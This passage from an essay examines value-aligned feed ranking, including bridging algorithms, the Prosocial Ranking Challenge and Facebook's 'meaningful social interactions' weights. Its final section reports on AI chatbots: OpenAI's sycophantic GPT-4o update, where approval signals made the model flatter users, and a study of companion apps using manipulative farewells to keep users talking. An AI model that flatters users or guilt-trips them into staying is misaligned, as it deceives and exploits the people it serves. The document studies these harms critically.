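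*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which treats values as a system in which some conflict with others. Caring about personal success, for example, tends to conflict with caring about everyone's welfare. Users say how they prioritise the values in life generally, and the software reorders their feeds to match. Starting from a complete system of values makes it harder to overlook one that nobody thought to request. However, people may want their feeds to follow different priorities when they are relaxing from the ones they live by.

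Both systems still serve the user. Someone who gives compassion a high weight will read more compassionate posts, which may or may not make them kinder to anyone. Scoring posts one at a time also leaves out what happens across a whole feed, which is why Kolluri and colleagues had to drop diversity of content. Similarly, a rating of the friend's essay doesn't measure whether any of her friends see it.

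### Favouring what opponents both approve

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X uses a version of it to decide which user-written corrections, called Community Notes, to display beneath posts. A simple version scores each post by the lower of two groups' ratings. Suppose Republicans rate a joke 5 out of 5 and Democrats rate it 2, while both rate a veteran's story about waiting for medical treatment 3. The story gets the higher bridging score, 3 against 2, even though the joke has the higher average, 3.5 against 3.

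Other versions favor writing with qualities that tend to help people who disagree talk to each other. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) reports that ranking news comments by constructiveness and curiosity raised readers' ratings of respect, trustworthiness and interest.

The largest test of these ideas so far ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms, three of them winners of a contest for new algorithms and two added by the research team. Of the 9,386 Americans who took part, 2,729 kept the usual ranking for comparison, and a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of the rest.

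The five algorithms worked as follows:

- *Constructive posts up* raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Constructive up, toxic down* also lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging stereotypes* replaced some political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
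- *Diverse approval* replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
- *Added news* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level. A negative number is good in the first column and bad in the second.

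| Algorithm | Partisan hostility | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Hostility fell slightly. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.5, a change that on its own is significant only at the 10% level. Diverse approval, the algorithm closest to the textbook idea of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect, but it is too early to dismiss it. The margins of error overlap, and the algorithm relied on a model's predictions of what each party would like, which the researchers had not systematically checked.

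The results partly support the claim in the paper's subtitle that polarisation can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement". Daily time rose by 0.32 minutes on X, from an average of about 3, but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. Diverse approval cut time on X by half a minute. Stray and colleagues reasonably conclude that some platforms could do better for society without losing business, but the results don't support that conclusion for all platforms.

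The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent between eight and nine minutes a day on the three sites combined. A platform that also changed its mobile app would expose users to the changes much more.

### Is a warmer feeling a moral gain?

These trials are the best evidence so far that a ranking can be designed to serve a social value. But they mostly measured how users felt, and a change in feeling can be just a change of mood rather than moral progress.

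The effect can last for months, but it may last only while the ranking continues. Piccardi and colleagues asked about feelings one day after their experiment, and Stray and colleagues took their final survey while the new rankings were still running. The six-month trial found a small rise in general trust, but no significant change in empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Scholars also disagree about how much, if at all, dislike between parties endangers democracy.

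The hostility measure compares feelings about the two parties, so it can also improve because people like their own party less, which does opponents no good. In the six-month trial, people seemed to grow warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own by about the same amount, though neither change was significant by itself.

There is also a philosophical doubt, because Piccardi and colleagues' participants did not make themselves look again, as the mother-in-law in Iris Murdoch's example did. Most didn't know that anything had changed. Schuster and Lazar would probably say that the participants had come to a better attitude without exercising any skill.

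But ordinary feeds also influence people without their noticing. The group that saw extra hostile posts grew colder, while the other group grew warmer. Showing people fewer hostile posts each day doesn't make them virtuous, though it may give them more chance to reconsider. The change is easier to defend as protection for the targets of hostility than as an improvement in the reader's character.

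Evidence about that protection is still indirect. The surveys covered the feeds' users, not the people attacked in posts. Like other feed experiments, these trials also could not show whether people would write fewer attacks if a whole platform stopped rewarding attacks. Stray and colleagues expect they would. Facebook's experience with its 2018 formula suggests that people do change what they post in response to ranking, so the benefit to outsiders could be much larger than any of these trials could detect.

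### Lowering justified anger

Anger is sometimes the right response, both for someone writing about police beating a prisoner and for those reading the post. Yet under Jia and colleagues' rules, emotion alone is enough to raise a post's rating for partisan dislike from 1 to 2. They recognise this danger, noting that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is essential to politics.

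Piccardi and colleagues' threshold gives some protection to furious but accurate posts, because a post about one injustice is unlikely to promote four of the eight attitudes at once. Still, a third of the political posts in their participants' feeds passed the threshold, and some may have been fair complaints in harsh language. Even a true report that a party's leaders had tried to overturn an election would give readers a reason to dislike that party.

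The six-month trial makes the problem harder to dismiss, because one of the two algorithms that clearly reduced hostility did so partly by ranking posts with moral outrage lower. Ranking constructive posts higher had no significant effect on its own, although the difference between that algorithm and the one that also lowered outrage was too small to be sure of. Bridging by approval has a similar problem, because a small minority with a grievance that most Republicans and most Democrats find tiresome will get low ratings from both, even if its cause is just.

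Adding news reduced hostility about as much without deliberately lowering anyone's posts. Users who were shown the added news reported worse experiences, possibly because news is often unpleasant or because strangers' posts took up space in their feeds. A company worried about silencing protest might accept those worse experiences. Jia and colleagues suggest combining several values so that none dominates. A feed that lowered contemptuous posts could also raise well-sourced reports of injustice, but the company would need rules for telling the two apart and a language model to apply them.

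### Are the scores fair to everyone?

A model can apply the same rules to everyone and still make more mistakes about some groups. Jia and colleagues warn that a model that misreads the tone of a community's language may fail to recognise hostile posts from that community. A model could equally mistake friendly insults among members of a group for abuse and rank their posts lower.

A classifier can easily measure the wrong thing. In the six-month trial, Stray and colleagues dropped one that was supposed to detect nuance because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. Keeping it would have favored people who write at length over people who make a careful point in one line. The researchers also removed a profanity classifier that too often flagged constructive posts. They caught these faults by checking, and a company with hundreds of classifiers would have to keep checking all of them.

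GPT-4's totals matched those of two researchers who had written the rules, but people from other backgrounds might have rated the same posts differently. Overall agreement can also be high even if GPT-4 makes large errors in rating posts by a group that writes only a small share of them.

The effects may also differ between groups of readers. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Piccardi and colleagues found a significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how their feelings changed. But in the six-month trial, knowledge of recent news fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats, with no such fall among Democrats. The researchers compared many subgroups, so a few differences would arise by chance, but this one is large compared with its margin of error.

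A finding that readers' feelings did not differ by party is weak evidence that the model treated authors fairly. A platform could test fairness to authors directly by asking people from each community to rate posts by their own members, then comparing how often the model wrongly lowers each group's posts.

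## Who should decide what a platform optimises?

In the trials of re-ranked feeds, researchers decided that hostility between parties was bad and chose how far down the page to push it. On a working platform, the company's staff would make these choices. Critics have two concerns about who controls the ranking score. Some fear that staff would impose their own values on everyone else. Others think the company would never adopt a value that cost it money.

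### Is it paternalistic to rank for people's good?

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. A platform that moves angry arguments down the feed because arguing is bad for the user seems to do this, especially if the user likes arguing and never finds out. Most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X noticed no change.

The charge of paternalism applies to only some design choices. A platform that ranks a post lower because it ridicules someone is protecting that person from others, much as a law against harassment does. A platform that asks users which posts were worth their time, then ranks by the answers, is at least trying to follow their own judgement. The charge is strongest when designers promote an ideal that many users don't share, as they might if they built a feed around relieving suffering.

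Designers usually reply that every ranking, including one based on engagement, reflects someone's values. Even showing the newest posts first gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

Still, the reply doesn't entitle designers to promote whatever they like. People who choose a newest-first feed understand the rule and can predict what it will do. If a model scores posts for wisdom, users have to trust the company's idea of wisdom, so they have more reason to ask who chose it and how they can object.

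Campbell (2025), a philosopher, goes to the other extreme in *The Commodification of Attention*, defending coercive paternalism and calling for governments to abolish the attention economy by law. The argument starts from Elizabeth Anderson's work on commercial surrogacy, which holds that something is a proper commodity only if market norms are the right way to govern how people produce, exchange and enjoy it. Competition between restaurants tends to improve the food, but competition for attention pushes companies into every part of life, because each has to go further than its rivals and people soon get used to the old tricks. For example, a school district in California sold advertisers access to its pupils, and the head of Netflix named sleep as a competitor.

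Campbell argues that a company cannot rely on its users' agreement to the exchange if its product weakens their ability to consent. People need attention to consent to anything, since they have to consider their plans before they can authorise others to affect them. Products that use stimuli far stronger than those people evolved to handle weaken this ability. Warning labels and other gentle nudges would still allow attention to be sold. If selling organs is wrong, Campbell argues, nobody would think it enough to nudge people away from selling theirs.

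The ban would apply to the business model, so Facebook and TikTok could continue by charging a monthly fee or having paying members subsidise everyone else. Campbell thinks little would be lost, since the attention economy offers users some fun at best. That seems to underestimate the loss, because people also use free platforms to find work, run charities and keep up with family, and some of them could not pay. Campbell also accepts advertising in a shopping mall or before a film, so a legislature would have to decide which spaces count as commercial.

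Abolishing the attention economy would not settle how a feed should rank posts, either. It would remove one reason for choosing bad weights, but a subscription service still has to put one post above another, and someone at the company would still choose the weights. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, even a platform with no profit motive harms its users by misreading their behaviour.

### Who else could have a say?

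Reformers have proposed at least four ways to take some of that choice away from the company.

| Arrangement | Who gains a say | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Co-design | Users, creators and other people affected, alongside engineers | The system's purpose, its data, its ranking goal and the tests of success |
| Competing feeds | Each user, and anyone who builds a feed | Which ranking that user sees |
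| Public-service recommender | Editors with a public mission | The order of the broadcaster's own programmes and articles |
| Citizens' panel | A sample of the public | Whatever the company or government agrees to put to it |

**Co-design** gives people the most say over the details. According to *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025), designers at companies usually think of a change, test it on past data and release it to some users, whose clicks help decide whether it stays. Users only evaluate the change, and only through measures the designers picked. Ekstrand and colleagues worry that designers who apply this process to "social good" will impose their own idea of it.

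The alternative comes from Scandinavia, where trade unions wanted workers to influence the computer systems that employers were bringing in. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a scale of participation that runs from designers asking people for opinions, at the bottom, to co-production, at the top. In co-production, users and creators have as much authority as the engineers, including over whether the finished system is fit to release. This gives users some power over what the product is, which they don't get from a control such as a button that hides a topic.

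People affected by a feed may know things that its engineers don't. Someone recovering from an eating disorder can tell a post about recovery from one that promotes the illness, while a recommender may classify both as the same interest. In a co-design team, that person could help define this error and decide how to test for it.

Co-design also gets difficult at the testing stage. Ekstrand and colleagues admit that even specialists struggle to interpret the measures, and that nobody can judge whether a system treats creators fairly by looking at one person's recommendations. They leave each project to decide how to resolve any conflicts between what participants want, and they expect the first attempts to be small.

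*Recommending With, Not For* sets out an agenda and reports no trial, but there is some evidence from a related kind of system. In "WeBuildAI" (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they would share out the food, and an algorithm counted each model's output as a vote. Participants thought the process was fairer, and the distribution improved too. But participants in a charity largely share its purpose, whereas a platform would have to reconcile users who want opposite things and shareholders who want revenue.

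**Competing feeds** avoid the need to agree on what a platform should optimise. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that outside companies should offer rankings for the big platforms. The social network Bluesky has allowed something similar since 2023. Anyone can write a program that reads the network's public posts and returns an ordered list, which the app will display as a feed. Likes are also public, so feed builders have some of the behavioural data that other platforms keep private.

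A feed can also serve a whole group. Rudy Fraser started Blacksky, which provides feeds and moderation for Black users. By 2024 people had created tens of thousands of feeds on Bluesky, though Leonhard Balduf and colleagues found that most of them ran on a single outside service. The number of feeds is evidence that people will build alternatives when a platform lets them, but not that users use their attention any better. On other platforms only a few percent of people use ranking controls, so the default feed probably matters a great deal. Choice of feeds also doesn't help the man in the angry argument, because anyone who enjoys seeing him ridiculed can pick a feed that shows it.

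**Public-service recommenders** are designed around a mission that predates the software. At Swedish Radio, editors grade each news item on how important it is, how long it will stay relevant and how well it reflects the broadcaster's public-service values, and an algorithm uses the grades to order the items. The public has an indirect say through the laws and regulators that define the mission. Listeners can also challenge an editor's judgement more easily than an algorithm's prediction of what people will click.

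The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, studied public-service broadcasters' recommendation systems in 2022, mainly at the BBC. It found that broadcasters used them cautiously and had trouble turning public-service values into measures. Engineers can therefore take their aims from an editorial mission, but they still have to work out how to measure success. A broadcaster also ranks a limited stock of material that it commissioned. Its editors could not grade every post on Facebook, and many people would object if a state-funded body tried to rank what their friends write.

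Citizens' panels can include people who don't use a platform. In December 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual spaces. Participants read a briefing, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered a survey before and after. The exercise showed that a company can organise informed discussion on a large scale. But Meta chose the question and was free to ignore the answers, and the discussion did not cover the weights its feeds use to rank posts.

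A panel seems well suited to deciding how much engagement a platform should give up for the sake of someone else, a question experiments can't settle. It would be a poor way to set hundreds of weights that engineers adjust every few weeks. A company could ask a panel to set limits and let its engineers work within them, provided that someone outside the company checked that they did.

### "Time Well Spent"

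Tristan Harris wanted outside standards of this kind. While working as a design ethicist at Google, he began a campaign called Time Well Spent, which James Williams helped to found. In a talk announced in Data & Society's *Databite No. 58*, Harris proposed a certification scheme for technology, modelled on organic food labels. It would rate products by how well they served people's own values and long-term goals, not by how long people used them. The talk also covered design standards for the choices that screens offer and a universal right to attention.

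Companies adopted the phrase "time well spent" more readily than the certificate. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would try to make sure its users' time was well spent. In its results for the previous quarter, Facebook (2018) reported that changes it had already made had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, an average of just over two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

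This fall came before the new ranking that Facebook announced that month, though many people have connected the two. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* attributes the fall to the company's decision to show fewer viral videos in late 2017. Facebook still chose to make this reduction, and could apparently afford it, since average revenue per advertisement was rising. According to *Facebook Aims to Soothe Wall Street Over News Feed Changes*, Zuckerberg told analysts that time on Facebook would become more valuable, because people who care about something are "willing to see ads to experience it".

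Harris had wanted an outsider to judge whether time was well spent. Facebook wrote its own test.

### What Facebook counted as meaningful

The new ranking scored posts by "meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg presented it as a sacrifice for users' well-being, predicting that people would spend less time on the site and get more out of it. Internal documents that Frances Haugen took from the company show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, *Wall Street Journal*). An employee in a training video cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the likelihood that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

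Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least about five different words. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A stranger's five-word insult therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. Suppose the angry argument drew ten such insults, and the friend's essay drew twenty likes and two thoughtful comments from close friends. The argument would score 90 points and the essay 80, despite the discount for strangers.

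Before choosing these numbers, Facebook's staff surveyed more than 69,000 users in five countries, in little over a month, about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Users said that whom they interacted with mattered more than how, which is why the formula includes closeness. The staff also looked at experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to see how much more the people who wrote them went on to post.

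This is consultation on Ekstrand and colleagues' scale. Users answered the question Facebook asked, and Facebook combined their answers with evidence about what would make people post more. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society told Metz that the research looked limited because the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. If some users had helped design the measure, one of them might have pointed out that it would count insults as interactions.

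### What happened next

The new ranking had some of the effects that Zuckerberg had promised. Content from close friends and relatives was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive material. BuzzFeed's list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people who argued about race or attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it. Its articles on animals and self-care got little attention.

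Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar stories. One Polish party estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. The parties, like BuzzFeed, had an interest in blaming the ranking, but Facebook's own analysts found some support for their accounts. In November 2018 they found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

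Facebook denied that its ranking caused wider divisions. In a memo about the press coverage it expected of the change, the company argued that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media and had fallen in several countries where many people use it. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but not to the narrower charge that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for provoking people.

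The reports conflict about whether the change reduced the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz describe tests from August 2018 in which time on the platform fell, as predicted, while the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz cites a research note from November 2019 attributing increases in daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed to the change. The two may have measured different things, since people could spend longer on the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook. In both accounts, the company gained daily users from a change it had described as a sacrifice.

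Facebook also came to treat the measure, which was supposed to stand for people's well-being, as a goal in its own right and a reason to turn down a proposal meant to protect well-being. By 2020 a team led by Anna Stepanov wanted to stop boosting posts that the software predicted long chains of strangers would reshare. Facebook had already made this change for political and health information, and early tests had reduced false content. Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the new measure).

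### How much is an angry face worth?

Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* investigation, that Facebook's staff also spent three years arguing about the "angry" emoji. In 2017 staff gave each of the five new reactions, including "love" and "angry", the weight of five likes. An employee soon asked whether this would favour controversial posts. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

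Several people then proposed giving the reactions different weights. At the last minute, managers were not comfortable with valuing some emotions above others, and "the voice of caution won out", as one employee wrote. Colleagues had pointed out that anger is a core human emotion, and that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

This was the worry about paternalism, raised inside the company. But weighting all the reactions equally was no more neutral than weighting them differently, because it went against the wishes of both the people who reacted and the people who had written the posts. Zuckerberg had once encouraged people to use the angry face to show they disliked something, and the formula then showed them more of it. Facebook's research later found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts.

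In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Metz found that staff had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the *Post*'s headline singles out anger even though every new reaction got the same five points. The numbers support this objection. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Before any adjustment for closeness, angry reactions would have produced about 2 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion from "love" and 63 billion from "like". Their influence was small overall and concentrated on certain posts,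 which may be why Facebook could remove it without losing any activity. That result is little guide to how much activity Facebook would lose by making larger improvements, such as lowering the 30 points for a comment.

### Does a better feed pay for itself?

Some critics had expected Time Well Spent to end up as it did. Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel argued in "Why Silicon Valley can't fix itself" (2018) that campaigners for humane design wanted to make technology more pleasant without changing who owned it or profited from it. They suggested that Facebook could accept shorter visits if closer personal interactions gave it richer data for selling advertisements.

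In *Pay Attention*, Michel and Gandon (2024) address a related argument to their fellow computer scientists. Most technical research deals with problems after they appear, by detecting false or violent posts and then deleting or demoting them. Michel and Gandon argue that preventing these problems will take political and economic measures as well as technical ones, because the large platforms depend almost entirely on advertising. Campbell's proposed ban is the most drastic such measure, and European regulators have begun to demand less drastic ones.

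Companies can reply that they profit from advertising only if people keep coming back. Their experiments support this reply more than critics usually allow. When Facebook sent fewer notifications and YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, use fell at first but eventually rose above its earlier level. Google halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages after Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang found that people who see poor advertisements learn to ignore all advertisements. In their 2015 paper, "Focusing on the Long-term: It's Good for Users and Business", they estimated that the company would earn more in the long run.

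A company that evaluated its staff on results over a year might therefore treat its users better without giving up profit. But companies choose which experiments to describe in public, and they have less reason to publicise a humane feature that they dropped after it lost money.

Independent researchers have found a contrary case. In "Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media", George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People wrote less toxic content, but they also spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, which a manager would see as a loss. Six weeks may be too short to detect a later recovery like YouTube's.

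Optimising for retention also protects only people who can leave. The man ridiculed in the angry argument may have no account to close, so his suffering costs the company nothing unless it upsets users or advertisers. The students who would have paid to have TikTok disappear kept opening it because everyone else did. A company that looks after its long-term profits therefore has good reason to remove clickbait and pointless alerts, but much less reason to protect outsiders or to help users who stay because everyone else does.

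### Ethics work without authority

Many companies and public bodies use workshops and checklists to get their technical staff to think about values. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of such materials for AI, finds that they mostly treat ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, even when they call for wider discussion. The materials also leave out workplace politics, including who has the authority to act on a workshop's findings.

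In *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people take a toolkit seriously. In autumn 2023, Sonja Rattay joined the technical staff of a large European city that had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data five years earlier. She worked alongside two teams for five weeks, then followed their meetings online for about three more months. The researchers recorded 13 interviews and took notes on 45 meetings. They focus on the more committed team, which had five core members.

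At a workshop, a team says what its project is for and whom it serves, connects the project to the manifesto's values, scores itself on each value, and lists ways to reduce the risks. One member then becomes what the researchers call the "Ethics Owner". In this team it was a data scientist, given the pseudonym Nadine. The team planned its work in three-week periods from a list of tasks, and anything not on the list would not get done, so Nadine rewrote the workshop's ideas as tasks.

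This worked fairly well. When the team decided to consider users with more complicated needs, Nadine added an instruction to involve a designer, in case someone forgot. But Nadine disliked the title, which "feels heavy", and had taken on making moral judgements for the others on top of ordinary work.

Some problems were too big for the list. The team had trained software to measure the usable width of pavements from images, to help people in wheelchairs, then realised that the city could use it to fine people for badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots, even where these blocked nobody. They were also designing an app to find accessible routes, and Nadine wondered whether it would take pressure off other departments to make the city itself accessible. The team could raise these concerns but had no mandate to decide them. The project manager said the decision would ultimately be "a sort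 of political choice" for a manager to sign off.

Rattay and colleagues describe the result as moral stress, a psychological term for the anxiety people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. Research on nurses has linked it to time pressure and unclear roles, and found it can lead people to avoid moral questions or leave their jobs. The workshops made the team better at noticing problems without giving it more power to solve them. Its members kept asking Rattay what they were doing wrong. Supporting one another helped them with problems inside the team, but they had no such support when a problem depended on another department.

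The study covers one willing team in a city government, so it can't show how common moral stress is among people who build feeds. A city is also a favourable setting, with a public mission and no advertisers. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), which draws on the experiences of AI practitioners more widely, reports "ethical fatigue" among people whose concerns were repeatedly given lower priority than delivery. Women and members of racial minorities felt extra strain when colleagues expected them to speak for everyone the team had left out. *Beyond the Algorithm* recommends building responsibility into the structure of projects, so that it doesn't depend on a few people who care.

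On a platform, that would mean giving someone other than the growth team the authority to change a ranking weight or stop a release. Facebook already had a well-staffed group of capable analysts whose job was to find harms. In 2019 they established that angry reactions clustered on misinformation, but Facebook kept counting those reactions in a post's favour for at least another nine months.

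## Does the approach carry over to conversational AI?

A chatbot gives one reply at a time, so it has no list of posts to rank. Its developers still have to decide which replies are good, and they do so mostly in training. They have a language model respond to prompts, rate the responses, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the ratings combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and is liked by users. The developers choose how much each signal counts, just as a platform's engineers choose the weights in a ranking score.

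### How a chatbot holds attention

User approval is the reward signal for chatbots that is most like a click. Users can rate replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. A model trained on approval can therefore become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing what they say whether or not they are right.

Other techniques affect the conversation directly. A reply that ends with a question or an offer gives the user a reason to continue, much as autoplay does. Memory lets the software bring up what the user said last week. Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, also express affection.

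*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works on people who know they are talking to software. People respond socially to a machine that gives social cues, such as jokes and greetings, and seems to speak for itself, even if it isn't clever. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

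Kirk and colleagues argue that a series of chats starts to feel like a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, neither seems replaceable, and past conversations shape later ones. A chatbot that remembers its user and adapts to them can create all three impressions. The user's perception is enough to change their behaviour, whether or not the software feels anything.

### The update that agreed with everyone

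On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. It initially assessed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user made the problem worse.

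For example, a user might complain that a friend has gone quiet, and the model could reply in two ways.

| | Main signal | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A: the friend is selfish and you deserve better | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reply B: the friend may be having a hard time, so ask her | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the developers add the chance of a thumbs-up with a weight of w, the ratings become:

rating of A = 0.5 + 0.9w

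rating of B = 0.8 + 0.5w

Reply A scores higher once w exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. Badly chosen weights in a feed show people the wrong posts from those others have written, whereas in conversational AI the weights change what the software itself writes for every user.

OpenAI's checks failed to stop a sycophantic update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call". It has since promised to block a release over such behaviour even when trials with users go well.

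OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake within days and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The account makes it plausible that approval data can mislead developers, as clicks do, but it does not show how much of the flattery came from that data. The evidence about testing is firmer. A trial that measured whether users liked the model could not detect that it was pleasing them too much.

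### Saying goodbye to a companion

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, so the app can detect when they are about to go. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

To see how companion apps respond to farewells, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in six popular ones. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected and classified 200 replies from each app.

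| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and studied for contrast, would lower it to about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed that it would suffer, pressed the user with questions, or hinted at something worth staying for. In about one in eight of the manipulative replies, it described holding the user back.

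The researchers then tested whether these tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye, and received one of six randomly assigned replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.23 |
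| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.93 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Protests that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Describes grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell them | 98 | 3.60 |

The promise of one more thing had the largest effect, raising the average number of messages by more than three, from less than 0.25. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who received this hook reported about as much enjoyment as those who got a plain goodbye, but considerably more curiosity. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the hook made the chat more moreish without adding value. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

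De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the user answered politely. After the chatbot had pleaded repeatedly, one user told it to take care of itself too. People learn not to walk out on someone who seems upset, and the manipulative replies exploit that habit to keep them talking in a way that a feed cannot.

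Companies might avoid such tactics if using them drove customers away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 for the neutral goodbye, 74 for the grabbed arm and 70 for the begging. The promise of one more thing averaged 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye, although people recognised it as more manipulative. Market pressure may therefore discourage the clumsy tactics while leaving the most effective one in use.

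The participants were paid to chat with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the hook kept them chatting less than 90 seconds longer than a plain goodbye did. This work doesn't show how hundreds of these replies would affect someone attached to a companion. The audit also doesn't establish whether companies designed the replies or the models learned them from fiction and user-written characters. It found none from Flourish, which suggests that a company can prevent them.

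*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, people most often gave their AI companionship a middling rating. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show whether loneliness led them to the AI or the AI made them lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI companionship was not usually a substitute for having any friends.

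### When the relationship changes the person

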